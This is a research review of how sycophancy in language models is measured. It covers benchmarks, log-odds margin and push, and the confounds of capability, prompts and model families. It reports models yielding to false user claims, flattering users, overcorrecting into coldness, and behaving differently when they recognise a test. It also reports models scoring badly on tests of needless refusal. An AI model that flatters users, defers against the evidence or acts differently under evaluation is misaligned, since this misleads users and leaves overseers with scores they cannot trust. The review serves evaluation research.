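Syco-bench, a separate project from *SycoBench-600*, runs four subtests on the same models, so the tests can be compared. They measure whether a model sides with the user over a friend, mirrors the user's position, prefers ideas credited to the user, and plays along with delusions. The relationships between the subtests are "generally weak", and Çelebi and colleagues put the correlations below 0.3, so one subtest would account for less than 9% of the variance in another. Syco-bench's developers suggest that either the subtests capture fairly independent behaviours or some of them don't measure sycophancy well.

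Research on models' internal activations gives some support to the idea that these behaviours are independent. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to separable directions in a model's activations. These directions are patterns of activity, and by strengthening or weakening them while the model ran, the researchers could change agreement and praise independently. Training might therefore reduce one without changing the other, although changing activations in a finished model doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect.

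### Crediting a justified change of mind

On a test like PARROT, where every user claim is false, a model that never yields would get a perfect score. *SycoBench-600* includes correct suggestions to prevent this. They also make it possible to measure correction selectivity, which in its simplest form is the rate at which a model accepts correct suggestions minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A model that never yields gets 0 − 0 = 0, and one that always yields gets 100 − 100 = 0.

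It also matters why the model changes its mind. If the support for a correct suggestion is fabricated, as in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a model can reach the right answer by trusting an invented citation. Pulipaka and colleagues instead wrote 55 scenarios in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through. When they applied SYCON Bench's scoring to GPT-5.6-Luna's replies, it recorded a flip in 25 of the scenarios, and in 14 of those their own judge found nothing wrong with the conversation. None of the eight models in the main study ever failed to update, so these scenarios are currently too easy and don't separate good models from stubborn ones. Stubbornness does occur when the user offers a suggestion without evidence, as Shapira and colleagues' figures for Claude Opus 5 showed.

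A model can also overcorrect in tone. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6-Luna to give cold, imperative advice and to challenge the user's premises. On 200 requests for advice, these instructions nearly eliminated validation and indirectness on *ELEPHANT*'s scorers and reduced framing to 19%, so the replies looked close to ideal. But their own judge failed 57% of the replies for ignoring or distorting what the user had shared. One reply to a person who had found compromising emails after a death in the family consisted of legalistic orders and didn't mention the grief.

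### Scores for current frontier models

The main study by Pulipaka and colleagues is the most useful recent comparison across developers because all eight models faced the same scenarios, simulated user and judge. With an ordinary system prompt, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6-Astra had 27%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 42% and GLM 5.3 55%. About two thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that removing a clause would fix them. On the scenarios that test for coldness, Grok 4.6 failed 26% of the time, while the other seven models each failed at most 5.5% of the time.

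When a system prompt told the models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its failures through coldness rose from 5.5% to 42%. Kimi K3 now had the highest sycophancy rate, at 22%. No training took place between the two measurements, so a paragraph of instructions can change a score on this test by 57 points. Under a third prompt, which also asked for proportionate warmth, Gemini's sycophancy rate was 25%, with almost no coldness. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

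The ranking does not reliably separate Grok 4.6 from GPT-6-Astra, because they differ by about one point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. Every scenario had two versions, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, the researchers kept that one, which raised the model's failure rate. If it would fail 24% of unselected scenarios and fail the same ones when retested, the selection alone would raise its rate to 1 − 0.76², or 42%, which is the published figure. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst performer, also drafted the scenarios, and the effect of that is unknown. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores for GPT-6-Astra and Fable 5.1 are for the previous versions.

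Developers' system cards, the reports they publish with new models, mostly compare a model with its predecessors. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight rise in what it calls "wet blanket" responses. Sonnet 5 still adopted most of the users' suggestions on the test by Shapira and colleagues. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as Anthropic's most aligned so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes how one model probes the target in about 2,300 sessions and another scores the transcripts on some 30 dimensions. The scores reflect Anthropic's own scenarios and judge, so they are not comparable with a PARROT flip rate or a *FIGS* failure rate. Anthropic also uses an auditing tool called Petri to compare its models with those of other developers. Outsiders can run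 Petri too, which makes those comparisons easier to check.

Even comparisons within one company are becoming harder to interpret, because newer models more often recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for how often a model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a substantive choice: 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the models' behaviour, so some of an apparent improvement may exist only under test.

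Outside studies do not all show sycophancy declining. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by Губайловский, reports on a Stanford study that followed known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

### A minimum set of measures

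No single existing benchmark is enough for a study that compares models in order to learn something about their training. A reasonable minimum would include:

- Accuracy without any pressure, with the answer to every question published so that others can calculate both follow rates and flip rates.
- The flip rate for a fixed false claim, placed in the prompt in one run and after the model's answer in another, on the same questions and with answer letters. Repeating one run with the claim credited to someone other than the user helps to show how much of the effect is deference.
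- The rate at which the model accepts corrections of its wrong answers, both from a bare suggestion and from valid evidence.
- Conflicts described from both sides, to see whether the model tells each party that they are right. This reveals deference in advice without anyone having to decide who is right.
- Conversations of at least five user turns, with separate scores for unwarranted agreement and for coldness.

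The last two need graders. Two graders from developers whose models are not in the comparison, plus a sample marked by people who don't know which model wrote each response, would expose the larger grading errors. All models should have the same system prompt, and any that can answer with or without reasoning should do both. Reporting the scores separately is best, since an average would have hidden that Gemini 3.8 Flash became less sycophantic but colder.

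## Separating a firm answer from resistance to pressure

A flip rate depends on how strongly a model preferred the correct answer before the user made a claim and on how far the claim moved that preference. A model with a strong initial preference can have a low flip rate even if the claim weakens that preference a lot. Training could change either quantity, so a study of training's effects has to measure both.

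### Margin and push

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, and Yao and colleagues measure the two quantities in log-odds, under slightly different names. The margin before pressure compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one particular wrong answer:

S₀ = log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

The logarithm is the natural one. At a margin of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 2.7. Sₜ is the same quantity after the user has endorsed the wrong answer, and the push is the difference between them:

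push = S₀ − Sₜ

With two options, the model changes its answer when the pressure toward the other option exceeds the margin by which it favored its original answer. With more than two, it can sometimes switch to a third option instead.

The table shows two invented models answering the same two-option question.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before the claim | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 98% | 88% |
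| Push | 3 | 2.5 |
| Margin under the claim | 1 | −0.5 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 73% | 38% |
| Result | keeps its answer | flips |

A looks more robust than B, although the claim moved it further, cutting its odds of being correct by a factor of 20, compared with 12 for B. A was still correct because it started with odds of 55 to 1, while B started with odds of about 7 to 1.

Changes in probability hide this. A lost 25 percentage points and B lost 50, because near 100% even a large change in the odds barely alters the percentage. For example, a fall from 99.99% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it takes a push of 4.6. The confidence shifts in PARROT are changes in probability, so GPT-4.1's shift of 0.01 doesn't show that the claim had little influence on it.

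De Marez and colleagues use the same arithmetic to break down the difference between two models. A's margin starts 2 higher than B's, but pressure lowers it by 0.5 more, so A's margin under pressure is 1.5 higher. Across 56 open checkpoints, they found that post-training helped mainly by raising the starting margin.

### Comparing models at equal margin

A fair comparison starts with questions whose answers both models know. De Marez and colleagues required each model to prefer the correct answer without pressure and to give it at least once in 20 free-form attempts. The second requirement screens out lucky choices between two options. Their comparison of base and instruct models retained only 87 distinct questions, which produced 28,704 paired observations. With so few questions, the analysis has to estimate uncertainty by resampling questions, because treating every observation as independent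 would make the results look far too precise.

The next step is to balance answer positions. If a model favours whatever is labelled A by one unit of log-odds, its margin will be one unit too high when the correct answer is labelled A and one unit too low when the wrong answer is labelled A. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the two margins removes this error.

The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the researcher reads the probability of each letter as the next token, once with the claim and once without it. Yao and colleagues then sort each model's known questions into fifths by margin and compare push and flip rate across models between groups with similar margins. The groups have to match in absolute margin because the firmest fifth might have a margin of 5 in one model and 15 in another. In one analysis, De Marez and colleagues instead rank questions by the average of two models'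 margins. This puts the same questions in each group for both models, but one model can still be much firmer than the other within a group.

Sometimes two models have few answers with similar margins to compare. Yao and colleagues found that the top answer typically led the runner-up by 2 to 5 units in base Qwen2.5 models of every size, but by 11 to 12 in the 7-billion-parameter instruct model in its chat format. An equal-margin comparison then sets the base model's firmest answers against the instruct model's least firm ones, which may come from quite different questions.

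When the margins do cover a wide range, the point at which a model starts to hold its answer gives a direct estimate of the push. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. Gemma was then told that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, it usually switched if its initial confidence was below a threshold and usually stayed if it was above. The thresholds were 77%, 92% and 96% when the other model's stated accuracy was 50%, 60% and 70%, respectively.

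Under Bayes' rule, the model should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy, so the thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%. The advice shifted the model's log-odds by about 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2, when the justified shifts were 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so even an adviser no better than a coin flip influenced the model.

### Controls for the push

Part of a push toward an option comes from naming it. To measure that part, Yao and colleagues used the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user's insistence. If an endorsement pushes a model by 3 units and a bare mention by 2, only about 1 unit comes from the endorsement itself.

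De Marez and colleagues used controls that stated the user's identity or offered a reward without naming an answer. These flipped fewer than 1% of answers, which shows that social framing alone has very little effect. The controls can't show how much of the remaining effect comes from naming an answer, because none of them names one.

The bare mention also controls for regression to the mean. Small changes in wording shift a model's margins, so a question with an unusually high margin under one wording will tend to have a lower one under any other. Because the push is measured from the initial margin, this drop looks like an effect of the claim. The drop is just as large with the bare mention, so subtracting this control removes most of it.

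Yao and colleagues also checked whether the letter probabilities matched what each model wrote, by reading the probabilities and then letting the model continue its answer. The written letter matched the most probable one in about 98% or more of cases for nearly all models. The main exception was Mistral's base model, which wrote no letter in up to 10% of cases. The letter probabilities would not show this, because the calculation rescales them to sum to one.

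Pressure applied after a model has answered needs a separate baseline, because a model is firmer when it can see its earlier answer. In the latitude experiment, Gemma switched after opposing advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. The model's margin when the user objects therefore differs from its margin on the bare question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, address this by replaying the conversation with only the user's objection deleted. An objection such as "Are you sure?" names no alternative, so it has no push in the sense used here, but researchers can still compare how often models abandon answers with similar initial margins.

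### When the scale itself changes

Post-training often scales up a model's log-odds, which makes pushes hard to compare. Suppose further training multiplies all of a model's log-odds by four and changes nothing else. A question with a margin of 2 and a push of 1 now has a margin of 8 and a push of 4. Although the push is larger, a model that always gives its most probable answer will flip on exactly the same questions as before.

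Comparing the models at equal margin doesn't solve this problem. At a margin of 2, a push of 1 leaves the original model's answer unchanged, while a push of 4 flips the stretched model's answer. The stretched model looks much more sycophantic, although the two models have identical flip rates overall.

De Marez and colleagues found that margins were 3.9 times as spread out in instruct models as in base models, so they also divided each push by the standard deviation of that model's own margins. In the example above, this gives the same result before and after the stretching. In their data, instruct models had larger raw pushes than base models, but the normalized pushes did not clearly differ.

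They still measure protection by the raw margin, because flips happen on the raw scale. Dividing both margin and push by the same number doesn't change which answers flip, but we can't tell from a normalized push alone whether a given answer will survive.

A more serious objection is that a wider spread can be a real change in the model. Suppose training makes a model much firmer on some questions and leaves the rest alone, so that the standard deviation of its margins rises from 3 to 6. If a claim still pushes every answer by 3 units, the normalized push falls from 1 to 0.5, although the claim moves the model as far as before. The spread also depends on which questions passed the knowledge filter. A study should report both the raw and the normalized push, and the case that one model is more sensitive than another is much stronger when the two agree.

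Kumaran and colleagues instead used accuracy to set the scale. They divided Gemma's log-odds by 3.3, the value that best aligned the model's confidence with how often it was right. This is the same kind of rescaling as PARROT's τ, but choosing the divisor by accuracy gives the numbers a clearer meaning. The right divisor may differ for other kinds of questions.

### The link to calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right. Post-training can make calibration worse while making answers firmer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruct versions and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1%. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), however,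 calibration got worse in five of eight pairs and better in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose calibration error fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

De Marez and colleagues point out a possible conflict: training that reduces overconfidence could also shrink the margins that protect correct answers. The effect under pressure depends on whether the training also shrinks the push. If it halves all of model A's log-odds, the margin becomes 2 and the push 1.5, so the correct answer is still more likely. If the margin falls to 2 and the push stays at 3, the wrong answer becomes more likely. Tests of accuracy and calibration without pressure would not distinguish these cases. Even in the first case, if the model samples its answers according to their probabilities, the chance of a wrong answer under pressure rises from 27% to 38%.

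De Marez and colleagues leave open whether this conflict occurs in practice. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a little evidence on the reverse effect. Qwen3-8B's calibration got slightly worse after it was trained to agree with wrong answers, but the change was not statistically significant.

Large margins aren't always desirable, because they also protect wrong answers from correction. The push shouldn't always be zero either. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires that answer probabilities stay the same when an authority merely asserts something, but separately requires the model to respond to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports an experiment in which training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure cut unsupported yielding by 33 points but also cut justified updating by about 50.

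### Closed models

Direct measurement requires token probabilities, which most of the newest closed models don't provide. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google stopped providing them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers switching to that model to remove requests for token probabilities.

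The best substitute is to ask the same question many times in fresh conversations. If a model gives the correct answer 45 times out of 50 and the wrong one 5 times, its estimated margin is log(45/5), or 2.2. If it gives 20 correct answers and 30 wrong ones when the user endorses the wrong answer, the margin falls to −0.4, so the push is 2.6.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, repeated each question 50 to 100 times to separate those on which a model always gave the same answer from those on which its answers varied. On business questions overall, GPT-5.4 switched to the user's suggestion more often than Llama 3.3 70B (20% against 13%), but on the questions where each model's own answers varied, it switched less often (30% against 54%). The overall ranking is reversed because GPT-5.4's answers varied on about 41% of the questions and Llama's on only 8% (calculated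 from the published rates). The comparison is approximate because GPT-5.4 answered a subset of 300 questions, and the switches include some away from wrong answers.

When a model switches from an answer it gave every time, Guo and colleagues call this pure sycophancy under "absolute certainty", but repetition cannot establish such certainty. At 95% confidence, fifty identical answers are compatible with a 6% chance of answering differently. That chance corresponds to a margin of only 2.8, which a push of 3 would overcome. Confirming a margin of 10 would take about 66,000 identical answers. The method can therefore separate doubtful answers from fairly firm ones, but it can't detect differences among the firm ones, which are the majority in many instruct models.

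Even so, a rough sorting of questions by how consistently a model answers them is informative. Huang and Zhang asked eleven closed models about moral dilemmas, 21 times each. A mildly confident opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 5 change its verdict 25 percentage points more often than in the replay without it. The increase was 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its original verdicts were most evenly divided, and 17 points on those where they all agreed.

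Asking a model how confident it is would be easier, but Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities track the evidence for it.

### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before answering, the probability it gives its final letter is weak evidence of how firmly it holds the answer. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) makes explicit that this probability is conditional on the reasoning the model has just written. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 8 of 10 runs and the wrong one in the other 2, and each time gives its chosen letter a probability of 99.9%. The margin calculated from a single correct run is 6.9, but the margin across runs is log(8/2), or 1.4.

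Repeating the whole process, including the reasoning, gives the more useful figure, and this has to be done under pressure too. It is expensive, and providers limit what outsiders can control. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers who had turned reasoning off to use the "low" setting for GPT-6.2 instead. Hidden reasoning also makes conversations harder to replay. Huang and Zhang could attach GPT-6-Astra's encrypted reasoning to each replay, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

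A push estimated this way can also combine different kinds of responses. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed calculations in 15% of its replies without pressure and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. Of the replies with calculations, 85% to 94% ended on the correct side. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often gave way without recalculating, and when given a fairly confident opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models ran without a separate reasoning stage, so any calculations appeared in their replies. When a provider hides the reasoning, outsiders can count how often the answer changes in each direction, but they can't see whether the model checked its work.

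## Why differences between model families are weak evidence

A plot of robustness against alignment sophistication needs two numbers for every model. Many tests measure robustness, but there is no agreed measure of sophistication, so a study has to use a stand-in. The stand-in has to be public, put models in a meaningful order, and not be inferred from the behaviour it should explain.

| Stand-in | Public? | Does more of it mean more alignment training? | Independent of robustness? |
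|---|---|---|---|
| Number of post-training stages | For open recipes | Only within one model's own training | Yes |
| Method, such as SFT or DPO | For open recipes, loosely for others | No agreed order | Yes |
| Release date | Yes | Often, but not always | Mostly, unless developers hold back models that fail |
| Developer's reputation | Roughly | No | No |
| Post-training compute | Rarely | It measures the amount, not the purpose | Yes |
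| Scores on other safety tests | Yes | Depends on the tests | Only if the tests don't overlap |

The order of SFT and DPO is meaningful only within one model's training, where DPO normally starts from an SFT checkpoint and adds to it. Across families, one developer may stop after careful SFT, while another may follow careless SFT with DPO on badly labelled pairs. In OLMo 3, reversing the labels was enough to reverse DPO's effect on the flip rate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traces sycophancy mainly to pretraining and SFT, with preference training in a secondary role. It covers SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu. Counting their training stages would miss that SmolLM3's preference stage uses a method called APO, while the other two use DPO.

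Total training compute, though seemingly more objective, mostly reflects pretraining, so it is a better measure of capability than of alignment. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) obtained this total for 21 of 26 chat models, estimating it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens where no figure was public. Among base models, the rank correlation between compute and capability was 0.965. Post-training compute alone would still combine training in honesty with training in mathematics and coding.

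A developer's reputation is a circular measure of its alignment sophistication, because people judge a developer largely by how its models behave. Knowing who developed a model does tell us something, though. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models on two safety tests after adjusting for general knowledge. The developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on one test and more than half on the other. But developers differ in their data, base models, methods and release policies, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

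A composite safety score could make the same model look sophisticated or crude, depending on which tests go into it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of needless refusal. Two benchmarks also gave similar rankings when both used a language model as judge, and sharing this format predicted similarity better than measuring the same concept did.

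Release date is the only stand-in for alignment sophistication that is public for every model and easy to put in order. But almost everything else about models has also changed over time.

### Six invented models

Suppose a model's flip rate is always 100 minus its capability score, and post-training affects neither. Developers with more money build more capable models and also give them more elaborate post-training.

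| Model | Capability | Sophistication | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 60 | 1 | 40% |
| C | 60 | 2 | 40% |
| D | 70 | 2 | 30% |
| E | 80 | 3 | 20% |
| F | 90 | 3 | 10% |

Sophistication correlates with the flip rate at −0.91, and the flip rate is 15 points lower for each extra level. Alignment training has no effect in this example, but someone who saw only the last two columns might reasonably conclude that it works very well.

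Comparing models B and C shows that sophistication does not explain the differences in flip rate, because the two differ in sophistication but have equal capability and the same flip rate. Real comparisons seldom include such a pair, and real capability scores are only estimates.

### Capability and size

Ren and colleagues tested how many safety benchmarks have this problem. They collected scores on 12 capability benchmarks for 27 base models and 26 chat models. Each model's capabilities score was the weighted combination of these scores that varied most across models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

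Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present higher scores as progress in safety when they come from a more capable model.

By contrast, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was −0.67 among chat models and −0.66 among base models. Base models have had no alignment training, so differences in alignment training can't have produced the trend among them.

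The test in that study counted how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues had already found that larger models do this more often, plausibly because a model first has to work out which answer the user would prefer, and more capable models are better at that. On a factual test like PARROT, capability instead helps the model keep the right answer. Baseline accuracy alone accounted for most of the variance in PARROT follow rates. The same confound, capability, can therefore make sophisticated models look worse on one test and better on another.

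Results from newer factual tests mostly agree with PARROT's. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked eleven models to prove false theorems and found a correlation of −0.68 between usefulness and sycophancy. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a clear exception, with the fifth-highest usefulness and the highest sycophancy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models abandoned correct answers less often but were not consistently better at correcting their own wrong ones. Size also leaves much of the variation between models unexplained, since *SyPS* (2026) reports that models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters differed widely in their sensitivity to social cues.

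Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, come closer to showing why capability matters. They tested eight models on logic puzzles, without reasoning, and had a user push a wrong answer for three turns. On the hardest puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, which the paper calls deference, and in 3.5% when they could, which it calls a flip. A more capable model can solve more of the puzzles, so it will adopt the wrong answer less often overall even if social pressure affects it as much as it affects a less capable model.

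Across the whole benchmark, the kind of task also mattered far more than the model. Models gave in on well-known facts 1.3% of the time and endorsed the user's personal choices 77% of the time. Two studies of the same models could therefore get very different results just by including different proportions of each kind of task.

Capability also has no fixed relation to other safety scores. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, which weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set from 21 to 40 models. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. We therefore can't assume that the capability confound always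 inflates the scores of better-trained models, so studies have to measure its effect on the test they use.

### Release date and reasoning

A newer model usually has a newer base model, newer data and newer post-training, and it's more likely to reason before answering. If any of these makes it more robust, robustness will correlate with all of them.

The correlation with release date isn't even consistent across studies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model received 60 opening messages in which a user faced a decision and said which way they were leaning. The researchers measured what share of the considerations in the reply supported that leaning. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and since 2024 the share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points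 a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. About 27% of the replies contained no considerations on either side. The researchers counted these as 50%, which pulls every model's score towards 50% and could hide a small trend, but a drop like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in PARROT would probably still be visible.

Comparing models that were released at the same time but trained differently can help check the effect of release date. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano came out together but differ widely in robustness, so release date alone doesn't explain robustness.

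Reasoning is easier to isolate because many models can answer with or without it. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna both ways. On the hardest puzzles, Sonnet adopted the wrong answer in 19.2% of conversations without reasoning and Luna in 12.5%, while neither did with maximum reasoning.

The effect is not general, however. On the decision tasks in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, three models changed by only a few percentage points between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and not consistently in one direction. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) adjusted for each question's topic and correct answer, and still found that the link between reasoning and keeping a correct answer differed among Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found no consistent relationship between reasoning length and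 sycophancy in five models that work with images. Reasoning probably helps most when a model can use it to check the user's claim, and a logic puzzle gives it much more to check than a question about whether to take a job.

Reasoning can also change the correlation between capability and conformity. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had twelve models answer questions after other AI agents had unanimously given a different answer. Asking the models to think step by step reduced their conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%. With step-by-step reasoning, size and ability on the task predicted which models conformed, but neither was a statistically significant predictor when the models answered directly. The two direct-answer correlations were still about −0.46, so the lack of significance may be partly due to testing only twelve models.

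### System prompts, chat formats and languages

Researchers may not see everything a model receives. A chat product adds its own system prompt, and a company that hosts models may add one too. If the newest models, or those from the most careful developers, more often came with hidden instructions to be accurate, those instructions would create a correlation between alignment sophistication and robustness to sycophancy.

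Such instructions can have very large effects. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with two system prompts, identical except that one told the model to help users feel confident in the way they were leaning. With that instruction, the two models were more sycophantic than all 102 others, but without it they were only somewhat above average. Pulipaka and colleagues found clearly less sycophancy in all eight of their models when the prompt stressed accuracy.

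Researchers can check for this confound by sending the same questions to a model through the developer's interface, a third-party host and the consumer app. Large differences in the answers would mean that comparisons between models are partly comparisons between prompts. Çelebi and colleagues reached their models through several services, so identical settings at their end don't guarantee that every model received the same text.

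The chat format can also distort comparisons. Each instruct model is trained with particular markers around the user's message and its own reply, and it may behave more like a base model if these are missing or wrong. Commercial services apply the format automatically, but researchers who run open models themselves can get it wrong. Open models would then look less robust, and since they are also smaller and have less expensive post-training on average, the error would look like an effect of sophistication. Rerunning a few questions with the developer's official template and comparing the answers would reveal the error.

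Developers don't train models equally in every language, so the language of a test can affect how sycophantic a model appears. Shah and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B was only 0.8 points more sycophantic in languages with limited training data than in the best-covered ones. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, was 1 point less sycophantic in the languages with limited data. But in languages almost absent from training, its rate was 36 points higher than in the best-covered ones, the largest gap of the six models. Tests in Hindi and Khmer could therefore give opposite impressions of the same post-training. Repeating an English-only comparison such as PARROT in a few other languages would show whether the ranking holds.

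### Training for the test and noticing it

Developers can train on any public sycophancy test. PARROT's MMLU questions have been available for years, and anyone can now copy the wording of its false claims. Even a developer that isn't cheating might train a model to resist confident false claims in multiple-choice questions, because researchers measure that, without training it to resist other kinds of sycophancy. Developers with large post-training teams are more likely to do this, so their models would score well without being more robust in general.

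The usual check is to write equally difficult new questions and new forms of pressure. If a model resists pressure on the published test but gives in on the new one, its published score overstates its robustness. GPT-5's uneven results across tests would fit this explanation, but they don't establish it.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of three models. Although a system prompt said that the model was helping a real user in normal operation, the reasoning versions identified the conversation as an evaluation more often than the non-reasoning versions, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In a related experiment, prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised this rate by 13 to 27 points compared with ordinary writing.

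Newer models reason more, which may partly explain why they recognise tests more often, and this could make them look more robust than they are. Baek and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of evaluation, so test scores could be least representative for the most sycophantic models. The size of this bias is unknown because the experiments measured whether models noticed these signs, not whether their flip rates changed. Rewriting a benchmark in the style of ordinary users and comparing how much each model's flip rate changes would give an estimate.

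### Models are not independent data points

For the six invented models, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.91 runs from −0.99 to −0.38. If each developer then released a second model that was almost a copy of its first, the interval for all 12 models would shrink to between −0.98 and −0.71, although we would have learned nothing new. The formula assumes that each model is a separate draw from some larger population, which isn't true of near-copies.

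Real models are related in many ways. Two releases may use the same base weights. Models from one developer share data, methods and staff, and models from different developers can share data as well. For example, OLMo 3's preference training used answers generated by two Qwen3 models, so a study that counts OLMo and Qwen as separate families treats them as more independent than they are.

One remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws whole families at random, with replacement, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Desai and colleagues did this for their 31 families. Wang and colleagues resampled by developer and got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of harmful compliance. The method still treats families as independent, so it doesn't account for OLMo's dependence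 on Qwen, and it becomes unreliable when there are few families.

Treating all 22 PARROT models as independent gives an interval of −0.93 to −0.65 for the correlation between accuracy and follow rate. If the models carried only as much information as six independent models, one for each developer, the interval would be −0.98 to −0.09. The correct interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second, but its exact width is unknown.

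Small samples also produce correlations that disappear when more models are added. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety tests in seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with all 18, removing one developer's models could shift the correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39, depending on the developer.

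Finding no correlation across a few models is equally uninformative. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.16 across six models between a baseline bias towards answering "true" and giving in to pressure. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to 0.75, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation in either direction. In the same paper, GPT-4.1 gave in less often than o3 (13% against 18%), but its bias was already 92.5% before any pressure, which left it little room to move. Its lower rate is therefore weak evidence that it resists pressure better.

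### A correlation across twelve vision-language models

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of what we can and cannot learn from a dozen models. It tests whether open models that answer questions about images are harder to talk out of what they see if they process images more like the human brain.

The study measured each model's similarity to the brain by using its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. To measure sycophancy, the researchers presented each model with 6,400 false claims about images, such as that a visible object was not there. If the model disagreed, a second message increased the pressure. The models ended up accepting between 3.7% and 99.5% of the false claims.

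Overall similarity to the brain had no significant correlation with sycophancy, while similarity to the early visual areas had a correlation of −0.44. Shah and colleagues call the latter relationship reliable because its bootstrap interval ran from −0.74 to −0.03 and the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out.

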